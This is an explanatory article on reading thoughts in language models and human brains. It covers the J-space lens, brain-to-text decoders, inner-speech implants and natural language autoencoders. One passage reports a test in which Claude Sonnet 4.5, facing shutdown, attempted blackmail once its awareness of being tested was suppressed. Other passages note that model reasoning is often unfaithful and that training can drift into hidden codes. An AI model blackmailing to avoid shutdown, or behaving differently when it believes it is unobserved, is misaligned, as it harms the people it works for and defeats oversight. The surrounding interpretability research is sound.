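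But this experiment often failed. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap put the expected answer first in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the swap's strength raised that to 101. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that it represents them in a way that the vectors for number words don't match.

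### The other 93 per cent

Most of what a model represents about a concept lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues recorded activations for prompts of the form "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each result into a J-space part, made from 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance.

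Next, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the J-space part of each concept, and in 5% when they swapped only the remainder, scaled to the same strength.

This result is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers chose the lens vectors for their effect on the model's words, so these vectors should control which word it produces. Questions with an unstated middle step are a better test, because the model has to use the concept to work out something else. On these questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant part of the J-space fixed,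 so the remainder affected the answer mostly by altering the J-space at later layers.

Much of what the model does depends on the rest of the activation, outside the J-space. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

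Anthropic argues that if the model kept a separate copy of "France" for each kind of question, a single edit could not have changed all the answers. By the same reasoning, the Spanish passage shows that the model keeps some information in more than one form. It seems to use one representation of the language to answer questions and another to choose its next words. The model therefore has no single representation of the fact that the passage is in Spanish. Changing Spanish to French only in the J-space would make the model answer questions as if the passage were French but still write as if it were Spanish.

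Some information enters the J-space only when a task calls for it. The model can break lines of text at a consistent width, which requires it to track how many characters it has written. No numbers appeared in the lens readings while it did this. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the text and the model answered 46. Replacing the forties with sixties in the J-space changed this answer to 65, but the same kind of edit did not affect where the model broke its lines.

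This is a little like the difference between Ruth's occurrent thought about the pharmacy and the knowledge that guides her while she thinks about something else. The comparison isn't exact, because the model was using the line length all along, whereas Ruth's belief about the pharmacy may have no effect on her while she watches football.

### How many thoughts at once?

The researchers estimated how many lens vectors are active at one position by adding them one at a time to a reconstruction of the activation. They stopped when another lens vector improved the reconstruction no more than a random vector would. In the middle layers, the estimate was typically about 25. Together, these vectors never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

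In their contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of three responses that Anthropic invited, Dehaene and Naccache doubt that the model has 25 thoughts at once. They point out that most estimates of human working memory are only three or four items. Many of the 25 vectors may describe aspects of the same object or scene, so that together they make up a single "state of mind".

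Experiments with lists of words support the idea that language models contain discrete thoughts. When the model had read only the word "shark", the lens readings already included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, the readings were mostly animal words, including animals that were not yet on the list. Adding a single word from another category, such as a colour, removed most of the animal words from the readings. The model was apparently representing the category rather than each item.

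When a language model read lists of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of the words it had read at any one time, and only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache take this to mean that the J-space can contain many tokens but only a few coherent ideas.

Another experiment shows how many vectors one idea can involve. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a made-up scenario in which it works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the lens readings, which suggests that the model had recognised the scenario as a test. When the researchers removed 28 lens vectors with related meanings, including those for "scenario", "simulation" and "mock", the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts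 rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team and wrote another of the commentaries, suggests a simpler explanation. The edit might just have stopped the model from writing certain words, and a model that hasn't written that it is being tested may then behave differently. Under either explanation, the researchers found no single vector for the thought "this is a test" and had to choose a group of vectors themselves.

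### Settling on one reading

Dehaene and Naccache also asked whether content enters the J-space all at once, as their global workspace theory predicts for conscious perception in people. They wrote in their first draft that the evidence was missing. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment similar to the one with faint vowels.

They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and ended them with a blend of two countries. To make the blend, they multiplied the numbers that the model uses as its input for country A by α and those for country B by 1 − α, then added the results. As α rises from 0 to 1, the input changes from purely B to purely A. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences.

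At each layer, they measured where the activation lay on a line from its value for pure B (0) to its value for pure A (1). In the early layers, this position roughly matched α, so a blend with α = 0.3 would come out at around 0.3. From about 38% of the way through the model, it was nearly always close to 0 or 1, and it jumped from one to the other when α passed a threshold. The most ambiguous blends came out as one country in some sentences and as the other country in different sentences.

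This is some of the best evidence that a language model's states can be discrete, partly because the main measurement used the whole activation and did not depend on the lens. When the researchers looked only at the lens vectors for the two countries, the switch became sharp slightly sooner. But no real country is halfway between France and China, so it makes sense for a model to settle on one. We can't tell from this test whether a model would also jump between two shades of blue, or between representing rain as likely and representing it as certain.

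Dehaene and Naccache found another sign of discreteness in the "spiky" lens readings, where a few tokens score far above the rest. They would expect this from a continuous system that imitates separate symbols. They add that a content's strength could still vary once it is in the workspace.

Steps in a calculation are less clearly separated. Another Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of its lens readings at successively later layers, but all three had begun to rise together much earlier. We can order the steps by where each was strongest, but it would be hard to say at which layer the model stopped representing 21 and started representing 42.

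### A set or a stream?

Even if single concepts are fairly discrete, they may not combine into anything like one current thought. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, make this point in the third commentary. They accept that the model has a privileged set of representations, which it can report and use in reasoning, but they are not yet convinced that these form a unified stream.

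In a stream, the current contents would influence what could enter next, and shared mechanisms would carry all of them to the rest of the network. Without that unity, some representations might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with fiction, with little contact between the two groups. A mind reader could list what was available at a given moment, but calling that list the model's thought would be misleading.

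Some evidence points towards a stream. Gurnee and colleagues found a small group of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that are especially good at copying lens vectors. They told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, planted one by adding a lens vector, and asked what it noticed. The model named the planted concept in 54% of trials normally, but in only 9% with those heads switched off. Butlin and colleagues find this inconclusive because Gurnee and colleagues chose the heads by their average performance over many vectors, so each head might copy only some of the J-space, or copy it imperfectly.

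They also worry that the method depends on the model's vocabulary. "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may be separate tokens although they mean the same thing, while "sheepdog" may not be a token. The number of active lens vectors could therefore be higher or lower than the number of concepts the model is using.

Gurnee and colleagues had the same concern, and developed a variant of the lens for longer words. It uses the model's average activation just before a word such as "photosynthesis" would naturally come next in a passage. When they used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven while the model was working out the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model's answer changed from Russian to German. The original lens could not do this, because neither name is a single token. So at least some of the gaps in the J-space come from the lens rather than the model.

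### Trying it on another model

Nanda and two colleagues tested the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model with public weights. They report in Nanda's commentary that they replicated the core claims, though the detailed results were mixed. With the lens, they found unstated steps when the model worked across languages or read text with typos, and swaps across languages changed its answers. The boundaries between early, middle and late layers were less clear than in Claude. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks may be because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

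The most important difference was in questions like the one about the spider. Swapping the middle step changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked at least as well. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" may differ mainly by a general "capital city" direction, so Qwen could combine "French" with "capital city" without representing France as a separate step. The evidence that a model represents the middle step separately is therefore much stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

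Nanda is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and he regards the J-space as a rough approximation of it. He argues that a concept needed by many parts of a network should have one consistent direction, for the same reason that programmers write a piece of code once and reuse it. A concept that only one process uses may not have a shared direction, because no other process needs it.

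What the lens can find also depends heavily on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's tokens include whole Chinese phrases, and several meaning roughly "what does this mean?" appeared when it read puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry. Suppressing these phrases made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. These results are preliminary, but if Claude has a similar state, a lens limited to single English words would not show it as one item.

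A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts are related, just as a list of active concepts could not show whether the grandfather kicked the baby. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a reading with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates them, and that the lens may miss further structure.

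## How are thoughts decoded from brain activity?

Several teams have turned recordings of human brain activity into sentences and pictures, even though the recordings are blurred or capture only a small part of that activity. How close this comes to mind reading depends on whether the person was looking at a photograph, trying to move a finger, silently reciting a phrase or letting their mind wander.

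### Why spread-out activity can be read

A decoder can read overlapping patterns of brain activity if they differ reliably from one thought to another, as with the three colours that shared two units. Suppose that each voxel in part of Ruth's cortex responds slightly more to "pharmacy" than to "bakery", by a fifth of the standard deviation of its random noise. A mind reader who looked at one voxel and picked the likelier word would be right 54% of the time. If the noise in each voxel is independent, the combined difference grows with the square root of the number of voxels. With 100 voxels it is 0.2 × √100 = 2 standard deviations, and the mind reader would be right 84% of the time. With 400 voxels, the mind reader would be right 98% of the time. Real voxels share some of their noise, so the gain is smaller, but weak signals from many voxels can still add up to a strong one.

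A language decoder also has to handle sentences that the person never heard during training, which it can do because words with related meanings produce related patterns of brain activity. *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* reports recordings from electrodes in the frontal lobes of three people who listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers compared the brain's pattern for each word with the list of numbers that a language model produces for it. The two sets shared enough structure that the researchers could predict the brain's pattern for a left-out word using only its relations to the other words.

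### From a scan to a story

Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, used this regularity to turn fMRI scans into running text. Their method has four steps:

1. Record a person's brain activity while they listen to stories. Each of the three main participants spent 16 hours in the scanner.
2. Fit a model that predicts the response of each voxel from the meaning of the words, much as Huth and colleagues did for their atlas.
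3. Give a language model the words decoded so far and have it propose many possible continuations.
4. Use the fitted model to predict the scan that each continuation would produce. Keep the continuations whose predictions best match the real scan, and go back to step 3.

The fitted model predicts scans from words, although the aim is to get words from scans, because a single fMRI image can reflect many words at once. The blood response that fMRI measures takes about ten seconds to rise and fall, and a storyteller can say more than 20 words in that time. The model therefore predicts the combined effect of a whole string of words.

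The decoder rarely produced the exact words. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the original. Matuschak's notes on an early version of the paper put it at 92 to 94%. He calls this misleading because the decoder was better at capturing the gist. For example, when a speaker in one story said she didn't have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who had not started learning to drive.

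The decoder also worked, less precisely, when nobody was speaking. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words*, participants imagined telling one of five short stories, and the researchers could identify the story from the output. When participants watched silent films, the decoder produced rough descriptions of the events. The researchers could also recover most of the decoded word sequences from either of two large regions alone, one in the prefrontal cortex and one further back, so the two regions carried much of the same information.

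### Likelihood times prior

Steps 3 and 4 are an application of Bayes' rule:

P(words | scan) ∝ P(scan | words) × P(words)

The term on the left is the probability of some words given the scan. The likelihood, P(scan | words), measures how well the words explain the scan. The language model supplies the prior, P(words), which is how probable the words were before anyone looked at the scan. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get probabilities we divide each candidate's product by the sum of the products for all candidates.

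Suppose Ruth hears "She took the prescription to the bakery", and the decoder has identified every word except the last. The language model gives "pharmacy" a probability of 0.6, "doctor" 0.3 and "bakery" 0.1. For one voxel, the fitted model predicts a response of 0.9 if the word was "bakery" and 0.1 if it was "pharmacy" or "doctor". The measured response is 1.0, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the noise follows a bell curve, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−(measured − predicted)² / (2 × 0.5²)), which is 0.98 for "bakery" and 0.20 for the other two words. The likelihood ratio is about 5 to 1 in favour of "bakery". A second, independent voxel with the same predicted and measured responses would raise it to about 25 to 1.

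| Word | No brain evidence | One voxel | Two voxels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | 60% | 43% | 18% |
| Doctor | 30% | 21% | 9% |
| Bakery (correct) | 10% | 36% | 74% |

The decoder still chooses the wrong word with one voxel, even though the evidence favors the right one. If there is no evidence, every candidate has the same likelihood, so the decoder outputs the words the language model rates most probable. The result is a fluent English sentence that doesn't depend on Ruth's brain activity, so fluency doesn't show that a decoder is working.

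Researchers can weaken the prior by raising it to a power λ below 1. If λ is 0.5, a single voxel is enough to make "bakery" the most likely option, with a probability of 54%.

Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, measured how much each factor contributes to decoding. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of one person listening to about 80 hours of speech. MEG detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They combined recordings of separate words into 100 short sentences that a patient might need, with a vocabulary of 92 words and five recordings for each word. They gave the decoder the start time of each word and the number of words in each sentence.

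| Input | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
| Brain recordings alone | 74.3% |
| Both, with λ = 0.5 | 36.6% |
| Both, with λ = 2 | 59.7% |
| Language model with recordings of other words | 88.3% |
| Language model with random noise | 97.1% |

Neither component helped much alone, but together they halved the error. Random noise as input produced worse results than the language model alone. A real decoder processes noise as if it were brain activity, so accidental patterns lead it to reject likely words.

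The researchers had also told the language model that the sentences came from a patient communicating basic needs. When they gave it a generic instruction instead, the error rate rose to 55.2%. So about a third of the remaining errors disappeared without any new information from the brain.

### When the answer leaks in

A decoder can also pick up clues that come from neither the brain nor the language model. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) analysed recordings of 723 people who read or listened to five million words in total. They cut a three-second window from the recording at the start of each word. Accuracy improved by about half, on average, when a neural network processed all the windows in a sentence together.

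People usually say several words in three seconds, so neighbouring windows contain some of the same recording. A network can line up the shared parts to work out how far apart two words began, and so roughly how long the earlier one lasted. This helps it guess the word, since "the" is shorter than most nouns. Jayalath and Parker Jones trained the same kind of network on artificial signals that contained no brain activity but overlapped in the same way. Its accuracy on the fifty most common words was 22.0%, compared with 22.3% for real MEG recordings.

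Processing each window separately, which hides the timing, gave an accuracy of 9.5% with real recordings and 5.8% with artificial ones. So the brain recordings contained information about the words, but much less than the original figures suggested. Any claim to have decoded thoughts needs a control like this, which removes the brain data and keeps everything else the same.

### Refusing to be read

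Tang and colleagues tested whether people could stop the decoder from working. Participants heard a story while they counted by sevens, named and pictured animals, or silently told themselves a different story. Naming animals and telling another story clearly made the decoding worse. People could also block the decoder by refusing to sit through the training, since a decoder trained on other people did little better than chance.

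This kind of resistance works by changing what the person is thinking about, so it takes effort, and the person has to know that someone is trying to read their thoughts. It doesn't change the prior, so if Ruth thought hard about animals, the decoder would still write grammatical sentences, and a reader might not realise that she had resisted.

### Pictures and printed words

The easiest brain activity to decode is a response to something the researchers chose, because they know exactly what it was and when it appeared. *AI system that can 'read your mind' developed in Israel* (Jeffay, 2026) describes Brain-IT, a Weizmann Institute system that turns fMRI scans into pictures of what people are looking at. According to Avi Blizovsky's *חוקרי ויצמן משחזרים תמונות מפעילות מוחית* ("Weizmann researchers reconstruct images from brain activity", 2026), the system sorts voxels that respond in similar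 ways into 128 groups. From these it predicts what kind of thing is in the picture and roughly how the picture is laid out. An image generator then produces a picture that fits both predictions.

With one hour of scans from a new person, the system matched earlier methods that had needed 40 hours, but only because the researchers had already trained it on other people. Averaged over four people, it beat those methods on seven of eight measures.

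The image generator does the same job as the language model in a text decoder. It has learned what photographs look like, so it produces a sharp and plausible picture whether or not the details come from the scan. Blizovsky points out that the experiments used only pictures people saw in the scanner, so they don't show that the system could read free thoughts, intentions or dreams.

In *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG*, Marquardt, Alchanat and Jain (2026) used electroencephalography (EEG), a much cheaper method that measures electrical activity at the scalp. One person read Sherlock Holmes stories one word at a time for 49 hours while 19 electrodes recorded this activity. The researchers randomly changed the font, size, colour and spacing for every word so that the decoder couldn't succeed just by recognising how a word looked.

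They then had the decoder rank the words in sets of 512 presentations from a single stretch of text. When the decoder had no help from the story, the correct word was among its top ten guesses 7.5 percentage points more often than when they shuffled the recordings. Some of this probably came from seeing the letters, because the gain in word decoding shrank by about a third without the electrodes nearest the visual areas. The researchers also chose the best stage of training using the same data they report results on, so the figure is probably a little high. The result is evidence that the scalp signal carries information about words, but the decoding is too inaccurate for anyone to follow a story.

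### Fingers and mouths

In *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Meta's researchers recorded the brain activity of 35 volunteers as they typed short Spanish sentences from memory, without seeing the result. One neural network processed half a second of MEG or EEG around each keystroke, a second compared the keystrokes across the sentence, and a simple language model corrected the spelling. The average character error rate was 29% with MEG and 65% with EEG, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. The final version of the paper appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026.

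If errors occurred at random, a character error rate of 29% would leave a five-letter word fully correct only 18% of the time (0.71⁵).

The sentence "El beneficio supera los riesgos" (the benefit outweighs the risks) shows the effect of the prior. The first network produced "El gefedisio suiera noa riestii", the second improved this to "El geneficon cupera los riesgoo", and the language model recovered the exact sentence. It did so even for a participant who had typed "Ek benefucui syoera kis ruesgis". With EEG, which provided weaker evidence, the system turned a sentence about "the presence of the types" into a string of real Spanish words about jealousy and acts.

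The system mostly reads finger movements. Its wrong letters tended to be close to the correct ones on the keyboard, and its internal patterns separated left-hand keys from right-hand keys. The volunteers presumably had the meaning of the sentence in mind too, but a camera pointed at their fingers would have provided the same information as the system with fewer errors. Jayalath and Parker Jones found that keystroke timing explains little of the system's performance, although it could have leaked information as word timing did for d'Ascoli and colleagues.

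A newer version used more data and was more accurate. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of nine people for ten hours each while they typed a total of 22,000 sentences. The average word error rate was 39%. For the best participant, the decoder got at most one word wrong in half the sentences.

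Surgical implants do even better, and they also read attempted movements. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), two people with paralysis tried to move their fingers as if typing. They typed up to 22 words per minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, who communicates almost every day by trying to speak. Every 80 milliseconds, a network estimates which speech sound he is attempting, and a language model finds the most likely sentence from a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words.

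Imagined speech lies between a movement and a thought. *A neural architecture for imagined and overt speech motor dynamics*, a 2026 paper in *Nature Neuroscience*, reports that a decoder could identify imagined speech with a median accuracy of 80.4%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. For speech said aloud, the accuracy was 78.3%. The Czech bloggers Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka explain in *„Čtení myšlenek“?* (2026) that the participants were nine patients having surgery for brain tumours, with electrodes on the surface of the brain. The patients imagined syllables from a short list, and the researchers analysed the brain's signals for moving the lips, tongue and jaw. The high accuracy therefore shows that the brain prepares imagined and real speech in similar ways, but it doesn't show that a decoder could find out what somebody means.

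### Words said silently

Zimmer (2025) describes a man with ALS whose implant identified, with 97.5% accuracy, the words he was trying to say. This success led researchers to ask whether an implant might also pick up words a patient did not want to say.

In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with severe speech problems who had electrodes in the motor cortex. They compared brain activity when participants tried to say, imagined saying, heard or read seven short words. Imagining a word usually produced a weaker version of the activity pattern seen when participants tried to say it. This signal may be too weak to trigger movement, which would explain why people can talk to themselves without moving their mouths.

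Three of the participants then said whole sentences in their heads, which the researchers had given them, and a computer decoded these in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33%. Two participants also used a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates between 26% and 54%. For each person, the researchers trained the decoder on up to an hour of inner speech and on earlier recordings of attempted speech.

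The researchers also looked for inner speech without asking for it. One participant memorised a row of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. The researchers could tell above chance which way each arrow pointed from activity in an area that controls speech. They could not do this when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she saw the same movements drawn as a line. The best explanation is that she was silently reciting something like "up, right, up". The signal became stronger when they told her to remember the arrows in words.

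In another test, two participants counted shapes of a particular colour. The researchers used a prior that allowed only numbers and ignored their usual order, because an ordinary language model predicts "four" after "three" and could have produced a counting sequence from noise. The decoded numbers still rose, so the decoder was picking up private counting, though inaccurately. The average increase from one number to the next was 0.48 in one participant and 0.33 in the other, whereas perfect decoding of someone counting in ones would give 1.

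An implant meant for attempted speech could therefore leak inner speech, and in all three people a decoder with no training on inner speech could decode some of it. Kunz and colleagues tried two safeguards. Brain activity also indicates whether a person is trying to speak, so they trained a decoder to output silence for inner speech. This worked on recordings, but they haven't yet tested it live. For people who want to use inner speech, they added a password. According to PsyPost's *Scientists develop brain reading implant that uses a mental password for privacy*, the user thinks "chitty chitty bang bang" to switch on the decoding. In a live test with one participant, the system detected the password with 98.75% accuracy.

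The password prevents accidental decoding, but it would not protect a user from whoever controls the device. The implant has to record inner speech constantly to detect the password, and someone with access to the software could remove the password requirement.

### The Qwen report

In December 2026, Antipov's *Ваши мысли больше не только ваши* ("Your thoughts are no longer only yours") reported that the Chinese language model Qwen had learned to read inner speech. The report links to the website of a research group called RuxyTrace. The group reanalysed one volunteer's public recordings from Kunz and colleagues' experiment, using the 50-word vocabulary, and made no brain recordings of its own.

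RuxyTrace trained a small network to convert signals from 128 electrodes into a list of numbers, and fed this list into the 18th of 28 layers in the language model Qwen. Qwen's weights stayed the same. The system reproduced 21 of 100 sentences exactly and got one word wrong in another 23. When given recordings from other sentences, it got none exactly right, so the brain signals were contributing to the result.

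The result is less of an advance than the headline suggests. Qwen got about half the words right, while the decoders that Kunz and colleagues had already run live got between two thirds and 86% right with a vocabulary of the same size. The researchers also tested whether Qwen could identify meaning, by asking it to choose the best of four descriptions of each sentence. It chose correctly 62 times out of 100 if it first wrote the sentence down, but only 25 times, the same as guessing, if it did not. The signals seem to have given Qwen words from which it could work out a meaning, rather than a thought it could use directly.

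RuxyTrace also tested the password. Its system blocked all 33 recordings it should have blocked, but recognised the real password in only 35 of 47 attempts.

### Thoughts nobody chose

Kunz and colleagues came closest to decoding free thought when they asked participants to think about, for example, a favourite food or a favourite film quotation. Their decoder produced more words for these verbal prompts than when participants tried to clear their minds, but the sentences were mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers chose not to publish the sentences because they couldn't tell whether the words matched what people had been thinking. This was sensible because a language model can produce plausible phrases by itself.

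Decoders that work from outside the head have done worse. *Towards decoding inner speech from EEG and MEG* (Csaky, van Es and colleagues, 2025) used only five words, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. According to Marquardt and colleagues, the decoders were 30 to 40% accurate at identifying words the participant read silently, but did no better than chance on inner speech, whether the researchers told the participant which word to think or the participant chose freely.

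| Type of activity | Source | People and sensors | Possible answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing pictures | Blizovsky | 4 people, fMRI | Any picture | Better than earlier methods on 7 of 8 measures |
| Reading silently | Marquardt and colleagues | 1 person, 19 scalp electrodes | Words in sets of 512 presentations | Correct word in the top ten 7.5 points more often than with shuffled recordings |
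| Typing | Lévy and colleagues | 35 people, MEG or EEG | 29 characters | 29% character error with MEG, 65% with EEG |
| Typing | Zhang and colleagues | 9 people, MEG | Natural sentences | 39% word error |
| Imagining syllables | Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka | 9 people, electrodes on the brain's surface | A short list | 80.4% correct, 16.7% by chance |
| Inner speech on request | Kunz and colleagues | 3 people, implants | 50 words | 14 to 33% word error |
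| Inner speech on request | Kunz and colleagues | 2 people, implants | 125,000 words | 26 to 54% word error |
| Inner speech on request | Antipov | 1 person, implant | 50 words | 21 of 100 sentences exact, none with swapped recordings |
| Free thought | Kunz and colleagues | Implants | 125,000 words | No intelligible sentences |

The error rates are not directly comparable, because choosing from a short list is much easier than choosing from a whole language. But decoders consistently do well when the researchers know what the person was seeing, saying or trying to do, and badly when the person decides what to think.

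### What better sensors would fix

Some of these failures are due to the equipment. In Meta's typing experiment, switching from EEG to MEG cut the character error rate by more than half on the same task. Training data matters just as much. *Text without typing* reports that the character error rate of the newer system's first stage fell from about 50% after 20 hours of recordings to 25% after 90 hours, with no sign of levelling off. Each doubling of the data cut the error rate by about 11 or 12 points, so the next cut of that size would take about 180 hours of recordings if the trend continued. Marquardt and colleagues also found that accuracy kept rising with the amount of data. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) points out that Meta's system still needs a scanner the size of a room and learns from typing, which the patients it is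 meant for cannot do.

More recordings won't help train a decoder for Ruth's inner monologue unless researchers can match them with what she was thinking at each moment, which is what the decoder is meant to detect. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that such training data "cannot exist". If Ruth reports a thought afterwards, nobody can tell whether she had it half a second or two seconds earlier, and brain signals change within hundredths of a second. If the researchers tell her which words to think, they have to trust that she thought them.

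The counting experiment partly solves this problem. Researchers can train a decoder on sentences that people silently repeat on request, then test it in a situation where they have good reason to know what people are thinking. This won't work for most thoughts. If a decoder's output indicated that Ruth had briefly wondered about her coat, but she didn't remember doing so, the researchers would have to decide whether to trust the decoder or Ruth. There may not always be a fact that settles which is right, as Dennett and Kinsbourne argued about perception.

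Other limits come from the nature of thought. A decoder that can output only sentences will produce one even if the person was thinking without words, as the woman wondering about the car and the truck said she was. Kunz and colleagues suggest that motor cortex may reveal only thoughts that people put into words, such as counting or recalling lyrics, and that a private monologue may not unfold as definite sentences at all. If so, better electrodes in motor cortex would not remove these limits.

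Standing beliefs are even harder to decode, because they may leave no trace in a recording while the person is thinking about something else. To find out when Ruth believes the pharmacy closes, a mind reader would first have to get her to think about it, most simply by asking her.

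## How are an AI model's thoughts put into words?

People can ask a language model what it is thinking, just as they can ask Ruth, but researchers can also try to translate its activations into words. They can check a translation by turning the words back into numbers and comparing those with the original activation. This is possible because they can copy an activation exactly, which nobody can do with the state of a brain.

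### A log of thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes thought logging as an ambitious goal for this kind of work. A thought log would list a system's propositional attitudes as they change over time. A propositional attitude is a stance, such as believing or wanting, towards a proposition. The log of a chess program might contain the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

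A list of active concepts would not be enough to show what a system is thinking. Chalmers points out that if "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition leaves out the system's attitude toward it. A system that represents banks refusing loans to some group might believe that this happens or might be trying to make it happen.

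Chalmers names several obstacles to logging an AI system's thoughts. A full log could be infinite, since anyone who believes that the pharmacy closes at six arguably also believes that it closes at six or Paris is in Spain, and any other proposition could replace the one about Paris. He suggests recording only occurrent thoughts, or only the most important ones. There is also no complete theory of what gives an internal state its content. Some theories base content on what causes the state and others on what the state causes, and neither approach seems to work for every kind of thought. In many theories, content also depends partly on the system's surroundings, which a record of its activations would leave out. Philosophers also disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs at all. Chalmers thinks a log could avoid this dispute by recording goals and representations in a looser sense that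 applies even to a thermostat.

None of the methods available when Chalmers wrote could fully put a model's thoughts into words. A probe, which is a small decoder trained to detect one thing in a model's activations, finds only what researchers already thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended, but they mostly find concepts rather than complete thoughts. A model's written reasoning comes in whole sentences, but it is often a false account of how the model reached its answer. Chalmers describes one partial success, in which Feng and colleagues used probes to identify names and countries and then work out which belonged together. This produced propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy," but only of kinds the researchers had chosen in advance.

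### From numbers to text and back

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method that produces sentences nobody has chosen in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model, called the verbalizer and the reconstructor, to describe the activations of the original. It works like this:

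1. The original model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation for one token at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through.
2. They insert this activation into a fixed prompt for the verbalizer, in place of the numbers that normally represent a word. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages describing it.
3. The reconstructor reads these passages, without seeing the activation or the original text, and produces a list of numbers.
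4. Training adjusts both copies so that these numbers come closer to the original activation. The original model does not change.

The researchers use the squared error, |h − ĥ|², to measure how close the reconstruction ĥ is to the original activation h. If h is (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ is (0.8, 0.6), the error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. They then compare the method's average error with the average error from always guessing the average activation. If these were 0.08 and 0.4, the method would have recovered 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 80% of the variance.

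The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which nudges its output towards the right numbers. The verbalizer outputs words, which can't be nudged slightly, so the researchers train it with reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reward for each is minus the squared error of the reconstruction made from it. Training then makes descriptions like the higher-reward ones more likely.

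This objective doesn't require readable text, so the two copies could end up using a code that looks like gibberish. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Opus to read a passage and list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of it. During the main training, they also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its initial writing style. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

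After the initial training, the reconstructions recovered 30 to 40% of the variance. By the end, they recovered 60 to 80% in three Claude models.

Unlike a list of words from the Jacobian lens, a description can include who did what to whom, so it could in principle supply the propositions that Chalmers wants. But a description's four or five points don't show that the activation consists of that many separate thoughts, because the method would produce separate points from any activation. The descriptions also use words like "expects" and "plans" partly because of Opus's guesses about what another model might be thinking.

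### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this description. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break.

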